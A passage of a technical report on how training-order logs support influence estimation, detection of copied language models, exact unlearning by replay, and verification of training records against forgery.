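To test whether the curve has practical value, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. The models did best on code when that text came at the low point of the curve. In runs where the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the best place for the text was before the drop.

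Meta's experience with Llama 3 fits this pattern. Training on mathematics problems at the end improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark, but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate close to zero. A manifest would show that the larger model had trained on the problems, but readers would need a log with learning rates to see the likely reason they had so little effect.

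Bordt and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate how much large models forget. For OLMo 7B, the direct contributions from the first 40% of training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a typical weight decay, the same was true of the first 10%. They conclude that the models have probably forgotten that text. That conclusion is less certain than the calculation makes it look, because early text also determines the weights from which later training starts. They warn that their experiments covered only benchmark questions, and that models may forget unique strings or personal information differently. A leaked password may therefore still be a risk even if it appeared early in training.

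The re-evaluation curve describes averages over many batches. It can show that the model retained little from a certain stage, but a low loss on one document doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that document. The text may be easy to predict, or the data may contain other copies.

### MAGIC: calculating the effect of leaving an example out

TracIn measures an example's effect at the steps that used it. Investigators often want to know how the finished model would have behaved without the example, which can be very different. In the toy run with A first, TracIn gives A an influence of 6. But B's later step pulls the weight toward B's target, which halves the effect of any change A makes. Without A, the final test loss would be 2 instead of 0.5, a difference of only 1.5.

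Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take all the later steps into account. Their method imagines giving each training example slightly more or less weight and calculates exactly how the final output would change. It works backwards through the run:

1. Start with the final weights and calculate how the chosen output depends on them.
2. Load the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch from the step before.
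3. Calculate how each example in that batch affected the output through this step.
4. Calculate how the output depends on the weights before the step, then go back another step and repeat.

In the toy run, this gives A an influence of 1 and B an influence of 0. The true effect of removing A is 1.5. The estimate is off because the method assumes a small change, and removing one of two examples is a large one. The method is much more accurate when the share of data removed is small.

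Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results with the predictions. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best existing methods. For fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%.

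These results depend on an exactly repeatable run. The initial weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness must be fixed, or retraining on the same data would change the output. The software can't keep the weights from every step, so it saves some and recalculates the rest using the original batches. MAGIC therefore needs an ordering log, but even with one, the rounding differences described at the start can prevent an exact repeat.

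The method may also require developers to modify the training procedure, because standard training can respond so erratically to small changes in the data that no simple prediction works. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't assess the text used before that. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on small image models and on fine-tuning, not on the pretraining of a language model.

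A single calculation for an output covers every training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the result can then predict the effect of removing any subset of the data without another pass through the run. An investigator could use the same calculation to compare the effects of removing one page, one website or everything from one supplier, though removing a large supplier's data might be too big a change for an accurate prediction.

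### OLMoTrace: matching text without an order

AI2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a much faster tool that doesn't use the training order. It searches the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data for phrases from the model's answers, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

The software is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each point in the answer, the software finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the data. It ignores passages contained in longer ones and, of the rest, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they match the user's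 question and the whole answer.

If OLMo outputs the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for instance, OLMoTrace shows pages with the same wording. The user can judge whether those pages are reliable, but the model might have learned the fact from pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is correct.

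Matching also fails when the wording changes, as happens with test questions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of 7 tokens but much worse than another method on passages longer than 15, because every renamed variable interrupted the match. The short pieces that remained appeared in many programs, so the true source no longer ranked first.

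With an ordering log, an investigator could tell whether the model was trained on a matching page once at the beginning or repeatedly throughout the run, and could rule out pages the model hadn't been trained on by a given checkpoint. They could then run the compute-heavy calculations only on the few pages that remain.

### What to keep for later questions

The methods need different records, and the log is never enough by itself:

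| Method | Order | Text | Weights | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoTrace | Not needed | All of it, indexed | Not needed | Seconds per answer once the index exists |
| Re-evaluation curve | Needed | A sample of each stage | Final model | One evaluation of the sample |
| Memorization over time | Needed | A sample, plus unseen text | Many checkpoints | One evaluation per checkpoint |
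| TracIn | Needed for the full version | Every example to be scored | Each step that used the example, or nearby checkpoints | Gradients for every example at each point |
| MAGIC | Needed exactly | All of it | Starting weights and optimizer state, with the rest recalculated | Three to five training runs per output |

A log with learning rates, weight decay and batch sizes is enough to predict roughly which stages of training a model retained best. To say anything about a particular document, an investigator also needs its text. Checkpoints are worth keeping because re-creating a lost one means repeating the run up to that step. Developers who expect to need MAGIC have to plan for it before training starts, since they can't make a finished run repeatable. Even then, explaining ten answers from a large language model would take as much compute as training it 30 to 50 times.

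## Training order as evidence that a model was copied

Companies that publish a model's weights often attach conditions to their use. Meta's license for Llama 3, for instance, requires products built on the model to say so. Someone who ignores the conditions can fine-tune the model, rename it and offer it through a website, where nobody else can inspect the weights. As Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed, the original developer can often still recognize the model if they shuffled the training data and kept a record of the order. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing still shows under the new.)

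The test works because models tend to retain text from later in training slightly better than text from earlier. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), written by one of the test's developers, gives the example of a checkpoint from step 80,000. Its loss was lowest on text from step 75,000, followed by steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, and highest on text from step 100,000, which it had not yet trained on. A model trained on a different sequence of batches had almost the same loss on all five. Fine-tuning a copied model weakens the pattern but usually doesn't remove it.

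### Correlating likelihood with position

The developer takes a random sample of passages from the log and has the suspect model calculate the log-likelihood of each one. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the passage's tokens, averaged here per token, and a value closer to zero means that the passage is easier to predict. The developer then ranks the passages by log-likelihood and by position in the run, and compares the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

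*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of passages and *d* is the difference between a passage's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Some text is easy for every model, which can hide the effect of the order. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model, one known to be independent. In a toy example with four passages:

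| Position | Passage | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Software license | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 2 | News report | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Poem | −3.9 | −4.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Recipe | −2.2 | −2.4 | 0.2 |

The correlation is −0.4 for the suspect model's own scores, mainly because the license came first and any model can predict it, and 1 for the differences.

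### Why a random shuffle gives an exact error rate

If the suspect model is independent of the developer's run, its four differences would be the same whatever order the shuffle had produced. The four passages can come in 24 equally likely orders, and only one gives a correlation of 1, so an independent model has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of matching the order perfectly. Three other orders, each with two neighboring passages swapped, give 0.8, so the chance of at least 0.8 is 4 in 24. The p-value is this probability that an independent model would get a correlation at least as high as the one observed.

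The calculation doesn't depend on what the passages contain. The text of the license may be easy to predict, but the shuffle was as likely to put it last as first. The calculation holds even if the suspect model trained on all the same documents, as long as its developer shuffled them independently.

Tests that compare training documents with other documents lack this protection. Banaei and colleagues took groups of 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted into their training run and compared them with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The comparison wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because the run had included other scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting such text in general.

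With many passages, a standard formula gives the p-value without listing every possible order. By chance alone, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of passages, or 0.001 for a million passages. A correlation of 0.01 would then be ten times the typical chance value, though too small to see in a plot. Kuditipudi and colleagues mostly measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages.

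The test also works much better with a good reference model. Without a reference, testing a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21, which is too high to count as evidence. The p-value fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to about 10⁻¹⁹ with the other Pythia model of the same size, which was trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

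### Results for fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Pythia and OLMo families. Nearly all were fine-tuned versions that other people had published. According to the paper's summary, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions.

Four of the exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. Three of these gave p-values of about 0.03 or more, so the test effectively missed them. Fine-tuning had also damaged these three, raising their loss on the original training data to between 4.5 and 5.6, from about 3 for the models they came from. The other three exceptions were OLMo models with p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence. Two of them came from a family for which the researchers had only the first epoch's order,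 so they had to use text that the models had retained less well.

To check for false alarms, the researchers tested six models, including Llama 3 and a Pythia model with a different seed, that had not been trained in either of Pythia's two published data orders. None gave a p-value below 0.1.

The test also revealed an apparent labeling error. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labeled as trained on the data without near-duplicates showed no correlation with that data's order, but matched the order of the standard data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* had left this model out because its checkpoints might not match its published order. An earlier release of the model did match that order.

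It takes a lot of further training to hide that a model was copied. After a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained from step 70,000 to step 140,000, a test of the data order in its first 70,000 steps still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The order of an OLMo model's first epoch was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, but the test needed 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

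Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a similarly persistent trace inside a model. They fine-tuned it on six datasets in turn, then for 30 epochs on all six mixed. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could still tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with 63% accuracy, compared with over 90% before the mixed training and 50% by chance. This test requires the model's weights, which a suspect is unlikely to hand over.

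The order test needs only the suspect model's answers. If a service doesn't report probabilities, the developer can give the model the start of each passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. This gave a p-value of 0.0002 for OLMo 7B, with one attempt for each of 3 million passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated in May 2025 that a test with 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at the price of GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model.

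### Tests that need only text

Sometimes a developer has only a collection of text, such as the posts of a social-media account, and can't query the model that may have written it. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two methods for this case.

The first method counts phrases of up to eight tokens that the text shares with each training batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. It requires no retraining, but it needs a lot of text. For text generated by a Pythia checkpoint from step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Since 1.28 million tokens is about ten novels' worth of text, the method is of little use against a single account. The researchers suggest using it to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a particular model.

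The second method needs much less text, but the developer has to repeat the end of the training run. They go back to a late checkpoint and train several copies on the remaining data, each in a new random order. If the original model wrote the text, it should give the text a higher likelihood than the copies do. With a 3-million-parameter model trained on short stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. The method stopped working once the suspect fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original run used.

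For larger models, the researchers used AI2's OLMo 2, whose last training stage has three versions that differ in data order. They generated 640 tokens with one version and used the other two for comparison. The median p-value was 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

These p-values are much less reliable than those from the query test. For an unrelated text, each of the three versions has a one-in-three chance of giving the highest likelihood, so an exact p-value cannot be below 1/3. The published values assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and the researchers had to estimate its spread from only two models. An exact p-value of 0.01 would require 99 retrained copies. If each copy repeated 1% of the run, together they would take about as much compute as training the model again.

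### False alarms and missed copies

The exact error rate depends on the shuffle. Suppose a developer trains on web pages first and on mathematics last. An independent model that is unusually good at mathematics would then assign higher likelihoods to the later text, and the test would wrongly identify that model as a copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore apply the test separately to each phase in which the developer shuffled the data. Shuffling with a formula like the one Marin abandoned, which left related data bunched together, is also a problem because it doesn't make all orders equally likely.

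A positive result also doesn't prove that anyone copied weights. All the standard Pythia models tested positive for the same order, even though EleutherAI trained each size separately. If a developer has published the data and the seed, someone else could have used them to train a new model in the same order. For the mislabeled Pythia model, the test can't distinguish a second copy of the standard model from a separate run on the standard data.

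The test can miss copies if their memory of the data doesn't closely follow the training order. *Hubble* (2025), a study that planted text in chosen parts of training runs, found that models memorized text less well when it was planted early, as expected. But *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training. Such a peak would lower the correlation and make copies harder to detect, but it wouldn't cause false alarms.

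A falling learning rate can also weaken the pattern. In the last training stage of OLMo 2 1B, where the rate falls steadily to zero, Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early had a large effect that mostly faded, while documents inserted late had a small effect that mostly lasted. By the end, the model retained the later documents only slightly better. They didn't run the order test, but their results suggest it would need many more passages for a stage like this.

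A more serious gap is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model hasn't trained on the original data, so it is unlikely to reflect the order of that data. Potts reports that pilot experiments detected distillation only with enormous sets of answers, perhaps as large as the original training data. Potts also leaves open whether a copier could easily remove the trace by editing the weights.

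### Alternatives that don't use the order

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a separate test for distillation. The test compares the distilled model with the model it started from to see which candidate teacher's answers have become more likely. In one experiment, the test identified the correct teacher after the distilled model had trained on only 32 examples. It requires a list of candidate teachers but not the training order.

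Several other methods compare the outputs of two models, so they can be used when the training order is secret or lost. *Stemma* (2026) tests one such method on model families that include Llama and Qwen, and measures how well its scores rank true relatives above unrelated models. A good ranking helps investigators choose which models to investigate, but it doesn't give the probability of a false accusation.

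Two models may also produce similar outputs because they were trained on similar data. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier comparison method, two independent Pythia models had a similarity of 0.80, while one of them and its fine-tuned version had only 0.77. The method would have wrongly declared the independent pair related, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different measure. Models trained on identical data scored 0.349 on average, while fine-tuned models and their originals scored 0.332.

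*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a permutation test to this kind of comparison, which shuffles the scores among the candidate models to test whether one is significantly closer to the suspect than the others. This controls for chance differences between prompts, but the closest candidate may still be a model that happened to train on similar data. The p-value in the order test relies instead on a shuffle that the developer actually carried out.

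### Why the order needs a trusted date

A developer who accuses someone of copying has an interest in the result and could easily fake an undated training order. They could take 100,000 public web pages, measure their likelihood under a rival's model, sort them from least to most likely, and present the list as their own training order. That order would correlate perfectly with the likelihoods even if the rival had copied nothing.

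To rule this out, the accuser has to show that the order existed before the suspect model did. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) require the same of watermarks and fingerprints, which identify a model by its responses to chosen inputs. In their procedure, the accuser publishes a commitment to the model and the evidence, with a timestamp that a judge can verify. Timestamping requires a trusted third party or a blockchain, and the researchers knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

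A developer could timestamp a Merkle root of its ordering log when the run ends, then reveal only some of the entries in a dispute. This would suit Kuditipudi and colleagues' proposal that developers who want to keep their data secret disclose only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

A false claim can still succeed when the date is genuine. Liu and colleagues prepared false evidence before the suspect model existed by altering images so that they would fool many models. With realistic thresholds, this worked against every scheme they tested, including in a test on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. An accuser could try something similar with the order test by committing to a list ordered from difficult text to easy text. Almost any later model would assign higher likelihoods to text near the end of the list, and using a reference model might not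 remove the whole effect.

The judge therefore also needs evidence that the order was random. If the commitment covers the files, the shuffling code and the seed, the judge can recompute the order and check that nobody sorted it by hand. The accuser could still try many seeds and keep the most favorable one, but the best of a million seeds would typically give a p-value of about one in a million, far larger than 10⁻⁶⁰. Taking the seed from a public random source after committing to the files would prevent this search.

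Finally, the judge should run the test on the accuser's own model. If that model doesn't match the log, the log can't support a claim about anyone else's model.

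## Replaying a run without chosen documents

A developer who agrees to remove a document from a finished model can't find it in the weights and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that removal normally means training a new model on the remaining data, which is often too expensive. With a detailed log, the developer can instead go back to a checkpoint from before the model used the document and repeat only the rest of the run without it.

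An earlier method also used a log, but didn't repeat any training. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh recorded which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights. To delete an example, they subtracted from the weights the changes made by every batch that contained it. This is quick, but as Graves and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't produce the model that training without the example would have produced, because each later change depended on the earlier ones. In the one-weight toy model from the discussion of TracIn, training on A moves the weight from 0 to 2, and training on B then leaves it at 2. Subtracting A's change gives 0, but training on B alone would have given 1.

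Trace-preserving replay, a 2025 method for language models that was substantially revised in 2026, repeats the later training steps instead. It is meant to produce weights that are bit-for-bit identical to those from a run in which the deleted examples had never affected training.

### The 32-byte record

A batch is often too large for a processor's memory, so the software processes it in microbatches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights after the last one. The replay log has one record for each microbatch:

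| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the example identifiers, in order | 8 | Confirms that the replay uses the same examples in the same order |
| Seed | 8 | Repeats random choices within the microbatch, such as which parts of the network to switch off temporarily |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the value the run used, so the replay doesn't have to recalculate it |
| Optimizer's step count | 4 | Keeps the optimizer's calculations in line with the original run |
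| End marker | 1 | Shows whether this was the last microbatch before an update |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 | Gives the number of slots to fill |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals accidental damage to the record |

These fields take up 31 bytes, and one byte of padding brings the total to 32. A run with 800,000 microbatches needs 25.6 MB. The checksum offers no protection against a dishonest developer, who could change a record and recalculate the checksum. (Forged logs are the subject of the next section.)

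The record is small because it contains a hash of the identifiers instead of the identifiers, and nobody can recover the identifiers from the hash. If each microbatch has four examples from a dataset of a million, there are about 10²⁴ possible ordered lists but only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 8-byte hashes, so roughly 54,000 lists share each hash. Someone who tried every list still couldn't tell which of those was the right one.

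To delete an example, the software needs a record of which slots the example occupied, so the developer must keep the full list of identifiers for every microbatch beside the 32-byte records. In the revised method, the replay software reads the identifiers from a separate plan of the run. The researchers also recommend a keyed hash and restricted access to the lists, which show whose data the model was trained on and when.

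### Blanking the examples and repeating the steps

The replay has five stages:

1. Find every slot that contained a requested example, and note the earliest step. The original version of the method also searches for near-copies, since deleting one copy of a page achieves little if the model trained on another.
2. Load the last checkpoint saved before that step. It must include the optimizer's state, because the optimizer's running averages also depend on earlier batches.
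3. Make a copy of the tokenized data without the requested examples.
4. Process each microbatch again in its original order, with the logged seed and learning rate. In place of each removed example, the software inserts a dummy sequence with a weight of zero, so that it contributes nothing to the gradient.
5. Update the weights at the same points as before. If every example in a batch has been removed, the software skips the update and doesn't advance the optimizer's count.

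The software has to add up the examples' losses, not average them. In an average over four examples, each counts for a quarter. If one is removed, the other three count for a third each, so the deletion changes their influence too.

The replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the first step that used a removed document. In an early trial on a tiny model, the researchers removed 45 of 2,009 examples but started from a checkpoint already trained on some of those 45. The resulting weights differed from those of the reference run by up to 0.029. In another small trial, they started from an earlier checkpoint and the weights matched exactly.

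For a model trained on windows, removing an example means removing a whole window. In the toy run at the start of this report, document D shares window 2 with the end of C. Blanking that window removes both D and the end of C. To keep all of C, a developer would have to blank only D's tokens, which the published tests don't cover.

### Why the gaps have to stay

Deleting the examples from the list and moving everything else up would change the set of examples in every later microbatch. With four examples in each microbatch, removing one from the first would pull the fifth example into the first microbatch, the ninth into the second, and so on to the end of the run. The examples that moved would also get different seeds and perhaps different learning rates, and the run might end a step early.

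The toy model shows the effect on the weights. Add a third training example, C, with target 3, and use learning rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three steps. Now remove A:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the gap | Skipped | B moves the weight from 0 to 1 | C moves it from 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Close the gap | B moves the weight from 0 to 1 | C moves it from 1 to 2 | – | 2 |

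Neither model has trained on A, so both are free of its influence. They differ because C used a different learning rate. Keeping the gaps also helps in practice because the processor handles arrays of the same shape in both runs and can add numbers in the same order.

An exact match is therefore meaningful only if the developer has declared which alternative run the replay should match. The usual definition of exact unlearning instead compares probability distributions, as in Yoon, Jun and No's 2026 paper on unlearning, also titled *Position*. Training is partly random, so retraining on the remaining data could produce many different models. By this definition, unlearning is exact if it produces each of them with the same probability as retraining would.

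A replay reproduces one model and leaves some batches smaller than normal, while a developer who retrained from scratch would probably fill them. A bit-for-bit match is very strong evidence that the software carried out the declared procedure correctly, but it doesn't show that the procedure is equivalent to ordinary retraining.

### Tests on Pythia and Llama

The main tests used models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In each test, the replay used a copy of the data with the chosen examples physically removed. The test compared this replay with a separate reference run that followed the same plan but gave those examples a weight of zero.

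For the first test, the researchers trained the finished 160-million-parameter Pythia model further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each update used 16 examples, in four microbatches of four. They first replayed the run without removing anything, and all 162,322,944 stored values matched the original. They then tried four patterns of deletion, and the weights and optimizer state matched the reference run every time.

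They repeated the test on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a random 5% of the examples removed, and all 2,775,208,960 values matched. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors that researchers use to test unlearning. A replay without 400 of the examples again matched its reference run exactly.

These results depend on removing the rounding differences described at the start. Each test ran on a single GPU with fixed software versions and settings that keep the order of addition the same. The original version of the system will not replay a run if any of these has changed. Before a developer relies on it, the system also trains the model twice for 100 steps and checks that the results are identical.

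The researchers haven't shown that the method works across several GPUs, where exact replay also requires them to combine their results in the same order. A later section describes work on exact replay across many machines. All the main tests started from finished models, so they covered further training and fine-tuning but not the original pretraining. A developer usually can't apply the method to a past run, because an ordinary run leaves no complete record of its seeds, microbatches and learning rates.

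### The cost of scattered deletions

The amount of training a replay has to repeat depends on the earliest affected step. If *r* documents each appear once, at random steps in a run of *N* steps, they divide the run into *r* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The first document therefore appears, on average, near step *N*/(*r* + 1). For a run of 100,000 steps:

| Documents removed | Average first affected step | Share of the run to repeat |
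| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100 | 990 | 99% |

Replaying from a checkpoint is unlikely to save much training when several documents must be removed, because they would all have to fall late in the run. The chance that ten documents all fall in the second half is 1 in 1,024. With checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, removing 100 documents would often mean starting again from the beginning.

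Real runs can require more repetition than the table shows. A document cut across two windows counts as two items, so removing it alone means repeating two thirds of the run on average. If the run goes through the data four times, every document appears in the first quarter, and removing one means repeating about 87% of the run. In the Pythia test with 5% removed, an average batch of 16 examples contained nearly one removed example, so at least one of the first few steps was almost certainly affected.

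Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, used the same calculation for an earlier method called SISA. They divided the data into shards, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions. Within each shard, they added the data in slices and saved a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete an example, they retrained only its shard's model, starting from the checkpoint saved before the slice that contained it. When a shard had many deletions, the earliest affected slice was usually near the beginning, so slicing no longer saved time.

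Sharding saves more computation because a deletion in one shard doesn't require retraining the models for the others, but Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared once there were about three requests per shard. Each model also learns from less data. On ImageNet, with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among the model's top five) fell by about 19 percentage points. Using more shards reduces the computation per deletion but requires training and maintaining more models, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of deletion methods, concludes that this limits sharding as models and datasets grow. Trace-preserving replay keeps a single model, so it avoids the extra models and the loss of accuracy, but it lacks sharding's protection against scattered requests.

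A developer can reduce the computing needed by handling deletion requests together. Replaying the run separately for each of 100 documents would take as much computing as about 50 full runs, while removing them all at once takes slightly less than one. Graves and colleagues note that EU law gives companies up to a month to delete personal data. Monthly batches could still mean nearly 12 full runs a year if new requests arrive every month. Nobody has tested the method on a series of deletions, in which each replay would also have to replace the checkpoints that the next one starts from.

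The developer can also schedule data that people are likely to withdraw for near the end of the run, much as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping such data in a few shards. If all of it is in the last 10% of the run, removing any of it means replaying at most that 10%. But Bergsma and colleagues found that the position of a text affects how much the model learns from it, so this ordering could make the model better or worse. The developer also has to guess correctly who will ask for deletion.

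### What an exact match leaves open

A model can be free of a document's influence and still behave as though it had trained on that document. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because it can combine what it learned from other material. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that, on TOFU, a model that had never trained on the questions chosen for deletion still answered many of them correctly, perhaps because they resembled the remaining ones.

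In the Llama test, deletion had almost no measurable effect on behavior. The average probability the model gave to the correct answers for the 400 removed questions was 0.168 before deletion and 0.167 afterwards. The model gave only 0.165 to the correct answers for the remaining questions, compared with 0.88 for a TOFU model that other researchers had trained. The Llama model had apparently learned little from the dataset during fine-tuning, so there was probably little for deletion to remove. The researchers didn't test it before fine-tuning, and they draw no conclusion about forgetting from these numbers.

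Deleting examples from the replay data also doesn't delete them from backups, caches or older checkpoints. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, 2025) and *TRACE* (2026) both found that someone with access to the models from before and after a deletion could sometimes recover some of the removed text, even after full retraining.

It isn't clear whether an exact replay would satisfy the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but according to Bogen and colleagues, lawyers and researchers still disagree about how this applies to trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on models developed with unlawfully processed data. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed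 personal data* (2024), regulators can order a developer to erase some of the data, the whole dataset or the model itself. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain the model. A developer with a working replay system might therefore persuade a regulator to accept a replay instead of ordering the model's deletion, but would find it harder to argue that retraining is impossible.

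## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking that a record is true

A log is useful only if it is true, and the developer who writes it may have reasons to lie. Matching hashes and a genuine date don't prove that the log is true, because a developer can hash one dataset and train on another.

The direct way to check a log is to repeat the training and compare the weights, but this takes as much computing as the original run. In 2020, Berghoff proposed that the checker repeat only a sample. In this scheme, the developer's signed hash tree includes the weights at a series of checkpoints, along with the document hashes, item numbers and settings described earlier. The checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random and asks for their data and weights, so the rest of the data can stay private. The checker then uses the tree to confirm that the developer signed for exactly these files,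 and repeats the training steps in those intervals.

A checker who repeats only a small sample of the training intervals can easily miss a few false ones. If *a* of *m* intervals are false and the checker repeats *v* of them, the chance of missing every false interval is about (1 − *a*/*m*)ᵛ. With 2,500 intervals, 5 of them false and 50 checked, that chance is about 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the checker would have to repeat about 45% of the run. A developer can also lie about how many steps an interval contained, so a few false intervals could hide a lot of training. Berghoff suggests paying more attention to intervals in which the weights changed unusually sharply, but warns that a developer could falsify neighboring checkpoints to smooth out the change.

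The checkpoints also take up space. Berghoff estimates up to 1 GB each for a network with 134 million weights, or 2 GB with the optimizer's state.

### Different batches, the same update

Even a checker who repeated every step could accept a false log. Rounding usually makes honest reruns differ slightly from the original, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance.

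Each update depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight toy model, with the weight at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, a batch of two examples with targets 4 and 2 has gradients −4 and −2. These average −3, so the weight moves to 1.5. A batch with targets 1 and 5 has gradients −1 and −5, which also average −3 and move the weight to 1.5. If the developer trained on the first batch but logged the second, a checker who repeated the step would find nothing wrong.

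A real model has millions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to find, but the developer needs only a close one. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the chance that one dataset can stand in for another approaches 1 as the batches grow. This is because the average of a large random batch is close to the average of all the data, so two large batches drawn from similar data produce similar updates.

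They tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For batches of 1,000 images that contained a particular image, they looked for substitute batches without it. The resulting weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶ in total distance. Even when they drew the substitutes from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴.

This is a serious problem for deletion requests. A developer asked to remove someone's photographs needs to change only the entries in the true log for steps that used them. The developer could then claim to have retrained without the photographs while leaving the model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no sequence of checkpoints and batches can prove that the developer left out a given item, unless the rules of training limit which sequences are possible and an auditor can confirm that the developer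 followed them.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues argue that the known forgeries are easier to detect than this suggests. They repeated honest training steps on two types of GPU to measure the rounding differences, then compared these with the errors from forged batches. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one at ordinary precision. A checker who has measured the rounding differences can therefore set a tolerance that excludes most forgeries.

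The gap nearly closed in one case, when the forger replaced a single example in a batch of 100 and the model used bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language-model training. The forgery's error was then either about as large as an honest run's or ten times larger. This case is the most like hiding one document in a language model's batch, although the largest model tested had under 6 million weights. The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. A checker who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, based on the differences they see on their own GPU, could reject an honest run from another type of GPU, for which Suliman and colleagues measured differences of up to 10⁻⁶.

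### When the order itself does damage

Someone can manipulate training even when the manifest is completely accurate. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows that changing only the order of harmless data can damage a model. The attacker controls the software that supplies the batches, uses a second, smaller model to estimate which examples are difficult for the main model, and sorts the data by difficulty instead of shuffling it.

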